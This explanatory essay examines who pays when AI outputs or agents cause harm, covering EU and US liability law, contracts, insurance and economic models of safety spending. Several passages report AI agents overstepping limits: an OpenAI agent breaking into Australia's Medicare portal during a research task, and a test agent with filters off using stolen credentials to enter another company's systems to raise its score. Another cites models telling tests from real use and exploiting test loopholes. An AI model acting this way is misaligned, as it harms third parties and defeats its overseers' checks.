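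A claimant must still show a defect, harm and a link between them, which is hard when the defect lies inside an AI model. The directive therefore lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These presumptions apply only to strict product liability claims. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a companion proposal that would have eased claims based on fault.

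The directive does not treat information as a product. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts do consider a machine's instructions when deciding whether the machine is defective, so the shredder firm would be liable. The customer would have more trouble suing the developer. The developer's AI system is a product, but the sentence that caused the injury is information, and a court would have to decide whether writing that sentence made the system defective.

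The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so most injury claims rest on state law. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes several routes that claimants have used. After a 14-year-old user of the chatbot service Character.AI died by suicide, a federal judge treated the chatbot as a product and was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that its output was speech, which the Constitution might have protected from the claim. In a case about Instagram and YouTube, a state judge held that the law shielding websites from liability for what others post does not cover the sites' own design, and a jury then awarded damages. In another case, a judge let a claim proceed that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers who used it.

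None of these decisions depended on who owned an output. Hilbert argues that they all assign responsibility according to the deliberate choices that shaped what a system did. These include the choice of its objective, its training data, the setting it runs in and the prompt, and the choice of how to respond once harm appears. On this view, each party's share should depend on how specific its choice was and how foreseeable the harm was. The shredder firm's share would be large, because it chose to print safety instructions that nobody had read.

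The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI companies. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced that June, would by contrast protect developers from some suits over errors by doctors, lawyers and other professionals who used their systems, if the developers published information about how the systems work. Since January 2026, a narrower California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

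### Contracts that move the bill

Companies can agree among themselves who will finally bear a loss. If a court orders the shredder firm to pay its customer $200,000 and the firm tries to recover the money from the deployer, its subscription terms will probably prevent it from recovering most of it. Under its terms of use in force in 2025, for example, OpenAI offered its service "as is", told users to check outputs, and limited its liability to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was more. Business customers also had to cover certain claims against OpenAI. If the deployer used a similar limit and charged $1,200 a year, the firm would recover at most $1,200 and bear at least $198,800 itself.

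An *indemnity*, a promise by one party to cover another's losses, moves costs the other way. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to defend paying business customers against copyright claims over outputs, on conditions such as leaving the safety filters on. These promises cover copying, not injuries. The developer might pay if the manual repeated a competitor's text, but the firm would pay if the manual caused an injury.

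The injured customer signed none of these contracts, so the contracts do not take away any claim the customer has. The EU directive also bars companies from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. Copyright owners are in a similar position. In a 2021 case about YouTube and the file-hosting service Uploaded, the EU's Court of Justice treated terms that banned users from infringing copyright as only one factor in deciding whether a platform was itself liable.

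Contracts do affect a victim when the first defendant can't pay in full. If the shredder firm had only $50,000 and no insurance, the customer would need to prove a separate claim against the deployer or developer to collect the rest. The customer could collect more if a supplier had agreed to indemnify the firm for injuries, but suppliers of general-purpose AI have little reason to offer that to a firm that can print any output without reading it.

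### Title for the person in charge, liability for the enterprise

Mukherjee and Chang would use one principle to decide both ownership and liability, but would assign the two to different parties. They are concerned with AI agents that plan their own work, choose their steps partly at random, respond to earlier exchanges, and adapt to what the user seems to want. For example, if a legal scholar often asks about comparative constitutional law, the agent might start adding foreign cases unprompted. After many rounds, nobody can say whether an idea began with the scholar or the agent. A log can't settle this, because it records what each side typed but not where an idea came from.

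They argue that this undermines liability as well as authorship. Courts can usually find either a user who controlled the result or a manufacturer who could foresee the harm. An adaptive agent reduces both the user's control and the manufacturer's ability to foresee harm, so sometimes nobody is liable, and sometimes the nearest person is blamed despite having little control. Their example of the second case is a driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash in a Tesla on Autopilot.

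A company might also profit from an agent while escaping liability for it. Mukherjee and Chang imagine hiring software that teaches itself to discriminate, though no manager intended it to and the law does not count the software as an employee. They acknowledge that American discrimination law already holds employers liable for such tools, even when another company built them, so the gap in liability is smaller than the example suggests.

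Under the proposed solution, *functional equivalence*, when reasonable records cannot show who contributed what, the law would presume that the author is the person who directed the work or the organization that commissioned it. To use this presumption, an applicant would have to name the person who directed the work, keep records of prompts and edits, and certify that a human had reviewed and approved the final version. Clear evidence that the system had worked without meaningful direction would defeat the claim.

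Liability would fall on those who control how AI is designed and used. In high-risk fields, developers would be strictly liable, and organizations that use AI would be liable for a wider range of harm than they are now. Both could reduce what they owed by showing good practice in testing, monitoring and oversight. For common, smaller harms, a fund like the American program for vaccine injuries could pay victims without requiring proof of who caused the harm.

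The copyright half of the plan may help the shredder customer more than it seems to. The firm could not honestly certify that a person had reviewed the manual, and an engineer who reviewed it might have noticed page six. But signing the certificate without reading the manual would be quicker, and the copyright it secures is worth little to this firm.

The liability half has a weaker premise. A court seldom needs to divide a sentence between a person and a machine to decide who pays for an injury, even if Mukherjee and Chang are right that nobody can. It can ask who sold the shredder, who skipped the check and who released the model, and it can hold several companies responsible for one sentence. If the reduction for good practice cut a careful company's payment from $200,000 to $100,000, the customer would bear the other $100,000 unless a fund covered it.

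The opposite rule, that whoever owns an output pays for the harm it does, is appealingly simple and would make firms think before claiming text that nobody had read. The table compares this rule with one based on sale and control, which current law mostly follows and which Mukherjee and Chang would extend. The British entries assume, as the UK government does, that the user owns a raw output.

| Case | Who pays if title decides | Who pays if sale or control decides |
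|---|---|---|
| The manual injures the firm's customer in the United States | Nobody, because the raw output has no owner | The shredder firm |
| The same injury happens in Britain | The shredder firm | The shredder firm |
| A rival copies the manual in Britain and injures its own customer | The shredder firm, which never dealt with that customer | The rival |
| The British firm sells its title to a company with no assets before the injury | A company that cannot pay | The shredder firm |

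Under the title rule, the same mistake on page six would cost the firm $200,000 in one country and nothing in another because of differences in copyright law unrelated to safety. Owners could also easily avoid liability by giving up title. If title is worth $50 to the firm and carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a $200,000 judgment, the expected cost is $200, so the firm would do better to give it up, leaving the customer with no one to sue.

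A milder version would keep the present rules and add that anyone who claims ownership of an output cannot deny responsibility for its contents. That would leave no victim worse off, and it might cover a publisher like the one in the mushroom case. But it would make no difference to the shredder firm, which already pays as the seller, and publishers could also avoid this version by giving up ownership.

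### A break-in that nobody would want to own

Some harm comes from an AI's actions rather than its outputs. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

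The research might have ended in a report that someone wanted to own, but the harm came from how the agent got its data. Nobody would claim to own the break-in, so no one would be liable under a rule that made owners pay. Rules about selling defective products also fit badly, because the Australian government was not a customer injured by something it had bought. The remaining basis for liability is control, and the obvious candidate is whoever ran the agent and gave it access to the internet.

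Control does not guarantee that anyone will be liable. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* describes the law as unsettled when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to touch. Computer crime laws generally require a person who meant to get in. For a negligence claim, Australia would have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in and failed to take reasonable precautions. Each new incident makes foreseeability easier to show, because a developer that knows of one break-in can hardly call the next unforeseeable. Hilbert describes another agent, running in a test with its safety filters switched off, that used stolen credentials to enter an unrelated company's systems. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of its actions over four and a half days, all apparently aimed at a higher score.

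Under the strict liability that Mukherjee and Chang propose for high-risk fields, Australia would not have to prove carelessness, provided that lawmakers counted an agent with internet access as high-risk. But strict liability only helps victims who know about the harm. The government heard of the June breach only in September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Mukherjee and Chang object to a separate new right in AI outputs partly because it would leave unclear who must warn people of a danger. In the Medicare case, only OpenAI could have had that duty, because it knew about the breach for months while the government did not.

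## How liability and ownership affect spending on safety

Making a company pay for the harm from a dangerous manual or a break-in helps the victim if the victim knows about the harm and the company has the money. It makes AI safer only if the prospect of paying leads companies to spend more on preventing harm. Economists worked out when that happens long before generative AI existed, and much of the theory comes from Harvard law professor Steven Shavell.

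### The cheapest way to prevent an accident

Early writers on accident law, such as Guido Calabresi, looked for the *least-cost avoider*, the party who could prevent an accident at the lowest cost. For the mistake on page six, who that is depends on how many manuals customers generate. Suppose an engineer can check one manual for $100, and the developer could train its model not to put safety steps in the wrong order for $5 million. Checking 10,000 manuals would cost $1 million, which is less than the training. If customers generate 100,000, checking them all would cost $10 million and the training would be cheaper.

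Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that this idea assumes either party can prevent the accident alone with a fixed amount of care. His own model lets care vary. A firm that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x), and the accident does harm h. The best amount of care makes the total, x + p(x)h, as small as possible. If an injury costs $200,000, the figures for the shredder firm might look like this:

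| Care | Cost of care | Chance of an injury | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1 in 100 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| An engineer reads the manual | $100 | 1 in 1,000 | $200 | $300 |
| An engineer reads it and tries each step on a machine | $400 | 1 in 2,000 | $100 | $500 |

Under strict liability, the firm pays for both its care and any harm, so it bears the total cost in the last column and has an engineer read the manual to minimize that cost. Under negligence, if a court sets the standard of care at one reading by an engineer, a firm that complies spends $100 and owes nothing, while a firm that skips the reading can expect to pay $2,000, so the firm again chooses the reading.

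The firm bears the remaining $200 of expected harm under strict liability, while customers bear it under negligence. Suppose the firm could also publish a guide to sharpening the blades that carries the same risks and would bring in $150. The firm would publish it under negligence, where it pays only $100 for the reading, but not under strict liability, where the reading and the harm together would cost it $300. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) makes the same point with taxis. If careful drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, fares leave out the cost of accidents, so people take too many taxis and more pedestrians get hurt. An AI company that met a negligence standard would likewise sell its product too cheaply, and its customers would use it for too many risky jobs.

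Under negligence, a court must also decide how much care was appropriate and how much the firm took. Courts cannot see some kinds of care, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, which is Shavell's example. AI development has many equivalents, such as whether staff followed up on a strange answer during testing. A negligence standard leaves out these precautions, so a firm has no legal reason to take them. Strict liability covers them because the court only needs to measure the harm.

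Outside the rules on defective products, American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) argued against the second condition in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. That condition would exclude nearly all use of AI because AI use is so common. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimated that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week.

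### When several parties could have taken care

The customer could also have prevented the injury by pulling the plug before reaching for the jam. If companies always paid in full, customers would in theory have no reason to be careful, though most people have other reasons to avoid injury. Courts can deal with this by refusing damages to careless victims. In Shavell's model, this defense leads both sides to take the right amount of care, because the company expects to pay careful victims and customers expect nothing if they are careless. The defense doesn't work against someone who followed the printed steps, which in this case included the dangerous one on page six.

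Sharing damages among several companies can weaken their incentives. Suppose the developer and the deployer could each spend $30 on a safeguard that would cut expected harm by $50. If each company pays half of any damages regardless of its conduct, a safeguard saves its buyer only $25, so neither company buys one. A negligence rule avoids this problem. If the deployer has met its standard of care and the developer hasn't, the developer pays all the damages, so it buys the safeguard. The companies would also buy both safeguards if they planned their safety work together, because they would spend $60 to save $100.

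*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, describes the law that replaced Colorado's AI Act in 2026. In certain discrimination cases over automated decisions, the new law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Companies may find such shares hard to predict, because juries seem to consider the effect of the percentages they assign. In some states, a victim who is more than half to blame gets nothing. The paper cites research by Best and Donohue, who found that juries in those states were less likely to put a victim's share of fault above 50% than juries in states where such a victim still collects something.

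Sometimes nobody can tell which party caused the harm. Suppose the provider's records are gone, and a court puts the chance that the model made the mistake at 45%, the deployer's template at 35%, and the employee's specifications at 20%. Courts traditionally hold a party responsible only if it more likely than not caused the harm, so the developer and the deployer would owe nothing. A developer that expected its probability always to stay below half would have no reason to take care. Shavell describes an alternative that some courts have used, in which each party pays in proportion to the chance that it caused the harm. The developer here would pay 45% of the damages. Over many such cases, it would pay for about as much harm as its model had caused.

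### A model of title and care

Shavell's theory does not mention who owns the thing that does the harm. The following illustration adds title to it. A firm sells some number of units, such as manuals. On each it earns a margin m, plus t, the extra amount it can charge because it owns the text. It spends x on care for each unit, which then causes expected harm of H/x, so doubling the care halves the harm. The firm pays a share s of that harm. Its profit on each unit is

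m + t − x − sH/x

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of liability. That happens when sH/x² = 1, which gives

best x = √(sH)

The value of title, t, drops out because owning the text adds the same amount to the firm's profit whatever it spends on care. Ownership therefore gives the firm no reason to spend more. This holds for any relation between care and harm, not just H/x, as long as t does not depend on what the firm spends.

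The share s matters a great deal. If H is 9, in dollars, the results are:

| Firm's share of the harm | Care per unit | Harm per unit | Care plus liability for the firm | Care plus harm for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | $3 | $6 | $6 |
| 4/9 | $2 | $4.50 | $4 | $6.50 |
| 1/9 | $1 | $9 | $2 | $10 |

As the firm's share falls, its own costs fall too, while the total cost to everyone rises.

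A share can fall below 1 because a court splits the damages, or because many victims never learn what hurt them. Shavell proposes multiplying the damages to correct for undetected harm. If only one victim in four traces the injury to the firm, making the firm pay four times the harm in each of those cases restores its incentive to take full care.

Owning the outputs can still determine whether a firm sells a product at all. Suppose a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, and care and liability cost it $6 a unit. It would not sell a product with a margin of $5 before those costs. If ownership adds $2 a unit, the firm sells the product and pays for the $3 of harm that each unit causes. Now suppose the firm pays for only a ninth of the harm, so that care and liability cost it $2 a unit, and the margin is $1. The extra $2 from ownership again makes the product worth selling, but each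 unit causes $9 of harm, and other people bear $8 of it.

Safety training works differently from an engineer's check, because it costs a developer the same whether the model answers a million requests or a billion. Let X be a single payment for care that covers all q units. Total profit is then q(m + t) − X − sqH/X, and the best payment is

best X = √(sqH)

With s = 1 and H = 9, a firm that sells one unit spends $3 on care and causes $3 of harm. A firm that sells four units spends $6, which lowers harm per unit to $1.50 but still leaves total harm higher, at $6. Title could therefore increase safety spending by bringing in more customers. Each use of the system would then be safer, but total harm would increase.

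By the earlier rough estimate, ownership of outputs might raise a developer's revenue by about 3%. If all of that came from extra sales, the formula implies that safety spending and total harm would each rise by about 1.5%. Raising the developer's share of liability by 3%, for example from 50% to 51.5%, would also increase safety spending by about 1.5%, but it would reduce total harm by about 1.5%.

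### Buyers who pay for safety, and title with conditions

The illustration assumes that buyers pay the same price for a safe product as for a dangerous one. Shavell's 1980 article covers the case where they don't, with restaurants and food poisoning as the example. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they treat the risk as part of the price of the meal, so a restaurant with a dirty kitchen loses business even if it can never be sued. In the illustration, if buyers bear a share b of the harm and know about it, they pay correspondingly less for a riskier product, and the firm's best level of care becomes √((s + b)H). A firm that pays a ninth of the harm itself, and whose buyers bear another third and know it, spends $2 a unit instead of $1.

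This no longer holds if diners know only the average risk across restaurants. A restaurant that cleaned its kitchen could not charge more, so without liability none would clean. Like those diners, the shredder firm may know that document-writing products make mistakes, but it probably can't tell which one makes the fewest. Buyers also have little reason to pay for strangers' safety. No customer of the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal chose it for how well it handled Australian patients' data.

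Ownership also affects spending on care if the law grants it only to firms that take enough care. Suppose a firm pays a ninth of the harm it causes, and so spends $1 a unit on care and $1 on liability. If ownership required $3 of care, the firm's total cost, including its remaining liability, would rise from $2 to $3.33, so it would comply only if ownership were worth more than $1.33. A firm that already paid four-ninths of the harm would comply if ownership were worth more than about 33 cents. The condition therefore works best when added to liability, because a firm that pays for much of the harm already takes most of the required care.

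The condition for title works like a negligence standard with a smaller penalty. A firm that misses the negligence standard is liable for all the harm it does, so it pays at least $6 in care and liability combined, compared with $3 if it complies. A firm that misses the condition for title loses only t.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company with $1 million that does $9 million of harm can pay only a ninth of it, however strict the law is. In the illustration, its spending on care therefore falls from $3 to $1 a unit. According to Shavell's survey, judgment-proof companies, which cannot pay for all the harm they cause, are also too willing to take on risky activities.

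Negligence handles the problem better than strict liability because a company that meets the standard owes nothing. In the illustration, meeting the standard costs $3 a unit. A company that could pay a quarter of the harm would also bear $3 a unit if it fell short, so any company that can pay more than a quarter will comply. Under strict liability, a company that could pay a quarter would spend only $1.50 a unit on safety.

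Owning AI outputs might lead a company to spend more on safety, because it would have more to lose. If the company with $1 million also owned a picture library worth $3 million, a court could take the library too. The company could then pay four-ninths of the harm, and it would spend $2 a unit on care. But its owners could put the library in a separate company that does nothing risky, and the extra spending on care would disappear.

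Shavell discusses several remedies. The law can require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, though this also keeps out small firms whose work is worth the risk. It can make a richer party with some control over the risk, such as a large contractor, pay for accidents caused by a poorer party. It can also require liability insurance.

None of these is enough for a catastrophe. A company worth $100 billion that caused $10 trillion of harm could pay for only 1% of it, and in the illustration it would spend a tenth of the best amount on precautions. A company also has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times what it owns or a hundred times, since either would bankrupt it.

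### Races between developers

Care can cost time as well as money. Suppose two developers are competing to release a new type of AI agent, and the first will win most of the customers, a prize of P. One of them expects its rival to release at some point in the next 20 weeks, with every week equally likely. Each week it spends on testing therefore reduces its chance of being first by five percentage points, at an expected cost of P/20. After w weeks of testing, its agent will do harm of $180 million divided by w, and the developer pays for all of it whether or not it wins. Its best choice is

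best w = √(180 ÷ (P/20)), with P in millions of dollars

When the prize rises from $100 million to $400 million, the developer cuts testing from six weeks to three, and the expected harm rises from $30 million to $60 million. A larger prize therefore makes development less safe in this model, whereas its size had no effect in the first.

Ownership of outputs probably adds little to the prize for releasing a system first. Patents on AI inventions could reward speed directly, because a patent goes to whoever applies first. Under copyright, a developer that released its system second could still offer customers the same title to their outputs. Title makes the prize bigger only by making the whole market more valuable.

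More liability has the opposite effect, and it affects every company in the race at once. A voluntary promise to test for longer binds only the company that makes it, which may then lose the prize to a less careful rival. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. They report that most such efforts remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices legal requirements.

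### Safety spending in an AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) gives the most detailed model of how companies along the AI supply chain choose their safety spending. In the model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency would lose money through fines or a damaged reputation.

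The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over the fee, decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally chooses how much to sell. Safety training means collecting examples and training the model on them, and accidents become rarer as the examples add up. Each firm aims for a target level of safety:

target = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

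Here *b* is the accident cost that training can remove, *A* is how much the firm's profit falls when its unit costs rise, *λ* is the price of one training example, and *β* is how quickly accidents decline as examples accumulate. If *β* is 1, the target is √(bA/λ), the same square root as in the simpler illustration. The amount AI saves the firm does not appear in the formula, just as *t* did not. But a larger market raises the target, as more sales did when safety was a single fixed cost.

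The provider's safety training helps every firm at once, so it is often the cheapest way to improve safety. But the provider may do too little of it, because it earns from safety only through its fees, and after bargaining it receives only part of what the training is worth to the firms.

Suppose eight firms pay by subscription, the provider and the firms bargain as equals, and examples cost everyone the same. Suppose also that the provider's examples fit each firm's work less well than the firm's own, so that 4 of the provider's are worth 2 of the firm's, and 16 are worth 4. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider collects 4 examples, though 16 would be best for the industry. If each firm's target is worth more than 4 of its own examples, each firm collects 2 more of its own to make up the difference. Together they collect 16 extra examples to replace the 12 the provider left out, so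 the industry pays more for equally safe chatbots.

In a large enough market, the provider may do so much safety work that firms add none, so the provider's choice alone determines how safe the chatbots are. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, are generally less safe in Tsoy's model because each firm has to do the safety work itself.

Competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because each hopes to gain an advantage over its rivals. But competition also reduces what each firm earns, which makes a safer product worth less to it. Total safety can therefore fall as a few more firms enter a small market and rise as more enter a large one.

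In an appendix, Tsoy considers what happens if the provider is liable for some of the accidents. If lawmakers only shift part of the existing accident costs from the firms to the provider, safety spending and profits do not change, because the provider raises its fees to match. A travel agency that used to expect $10 a day in accident costs might expect $6 and pay $4 more for the model. New liability, for harm that nobody paid for before, gives both the provider and the firms a reason to do more safety training, but it also makes AI less profitable, which gives them less reason to invest in it. Tsoy finds that the first effect is stronger if training can prevent most of the new costs.

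This seems to conflict with Shavell's finding that companies that split damages take too little care. But in Tsoy's appendix, the provider and each firm agree on the firm's safety training as well as the fee, so they plan together. The theory of ownership described earlier assumes instead that contracts often cannot describe the work precisely enough for a court to enforce them. A developer can promise a certain score on a published safety test, but it is much harder to write a contract that requires looking into every strange answer. Where contracts fail in this way, it still matters which company the law makes liable.

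Tsoy also considers direct rules. In this model, a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the firms never reduces safety training, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or stop firms using AI. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one provider and one firm, weak regulation could lower safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of costs and bargaining.

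The model leaves out several things that matter for the most serious risks. It covers ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. Companies in the model can always pay, extra safety training never delays a release, and the main measure of welfare leaves out harm to consumers. When Tsoy adds that harm in another appendix, the best level of safety can fall as well as rise, because a less safe chatbot is more expensive to run, so firms sell less and cause fewer accidents. That result depends on firms taking the cost into account, so it would not hold for an agent that harmed only strangers who never sued.

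### What liability did to innovation

Heavy liability could also stop companies from making useful products. The evidence comes from other industries, mostly medicine. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that among large American firms in the 1980s, higher liability costs went with more research and development, about 15% more at the average level of liability, presumably because firms were designing safer products. At very high levels of liability, higher costs went with less research and development.

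The clearest case of liability harming innovation involves medical implants. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by a company called Vitek began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and could afford to pay. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Many large suppliers that had sold materials to the whole implant industry withdrew. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, leaving out the two types of implant that had caused the lawsuits. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices after 1990, and the gap widened over time. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had easier access to other suppliers.

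DuPont and the other suppliers did not cut back their own polymer research, since implants were a small part of their business. As in the illustration above, a firm stops selling when care and liability cost more than its margin, and a supplier that earned a few dollars from each implant could owe millions. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

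Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They do not subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused, so this is not the net cost of liability. They suggest that AI could follow the same pattern, because a few large suppliers serve many small firms that would go bankrupt if something went seriously wrong. An AI developer that had to pay for every error in medical software might stop serving the companies that make it, and ownership of outputs would do little to keep the developer in that market.

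Legal costs can have a similar effect even when a company wins. In an encyclopedia article, Viscusi describes how the drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending its Copper-7 contraceptive device against four lawsuits. The device brought in only $11 million a year, and Searle withdrew it.

Lawsuits against the makers of a harmful product seem to do less lasting damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the companies being sued were about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of the same type. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuit ended. The companies did not file fewer patents, and they kept introducing devices of other types.

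The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer, judging by reports of deaths and injuries and by the wording of their patents. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that liability makes products safer, though it comes from an industry in which a regulator also has to approve many products. It supports liability for companies that design and release AI systems more than for suppliers that only provide a general ingredient. A developer of general-purpose models resembles both, because it designs the system, as Vitek designed its implants, but sells it to thousands of businesses whose uses it may know little about, as DuPont did.

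Between 1999 and 2019, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration collected reports of harm from about 100 types of device in a non-public database. In the same research, Galasso and Luo found that whether such reports were public significantly affected how likely lawsuits were. Injuries from AI outputs are often harder to trace than injuries from a jaw implant. A company that can expect most injuries from its AI to stay unexplained has a low share of liability in practice, regardless of the share the law assigns it.

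### Insurance for AI companies

Shavell shows that a firm with full liability insurance still has a reason to take care if the insurer can see how much care it takes and sets its premium to match. In the illustration, a firm that spends $1 a unit on care pays a $9 premium, for a total of $10, while one that spends $3 pays a $3 premium, for a total of $6. The firm therefore still chooses $3 of care, even though the insurer pays for any harm.

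If the insurer cannot see how much care a firm takes, a fully insured firm saves money by taking none. Insurers therefore cover only part of the loss. If the firm had to bear four-ninths of the loss itself, it would spend $2 on care. Shavell argues that even then the government should not ban or restrict the insurance, because without it firms would bear risks that they would pay to avoid.

Companies that cannot pay for the harm they might do have little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, someone who owns $10,000 and buys $100,000 of cover pays to insure $90,000 he could never have lost. Making insurance compulsory solves this problem, but it improves safety only if insurers can judge the risk. Otherwise, it makes careless firms take even less care.

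Much of the insurance against AI losses currently appears to come from policies that companies already had. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far. These policies include developers' liability insurance and the insurance other businesses buy to protect themselves. This helps the victims of ordinary errors but does less for safety, because a general business policy may cost the shredder firm the same whether or not an engineer reads its manuals.

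To charge careful developers less, an insurer would need a reliable way to measure how safe their models are. Bengio and colleagues report that testing models before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. An insurer that relied on such tests would undercharge for a model that behaved well only during testing.

The largest risks are harder still to insure, because there are no past losses to base a premium on. Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, has proposed special rules for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. The developer would be liable whether or not it was careless, no one else would be liable, and the law would limit how much it owed. Many countries treat nuclear power plants in roughly this way. Putting all the liability on one company avoids the problem of split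 damages, and with a limit, insurers know the most they could lose. But once damages reach the limit, the developer pays nothing more, so it has no financial reason to stop a disaster from getting worse.
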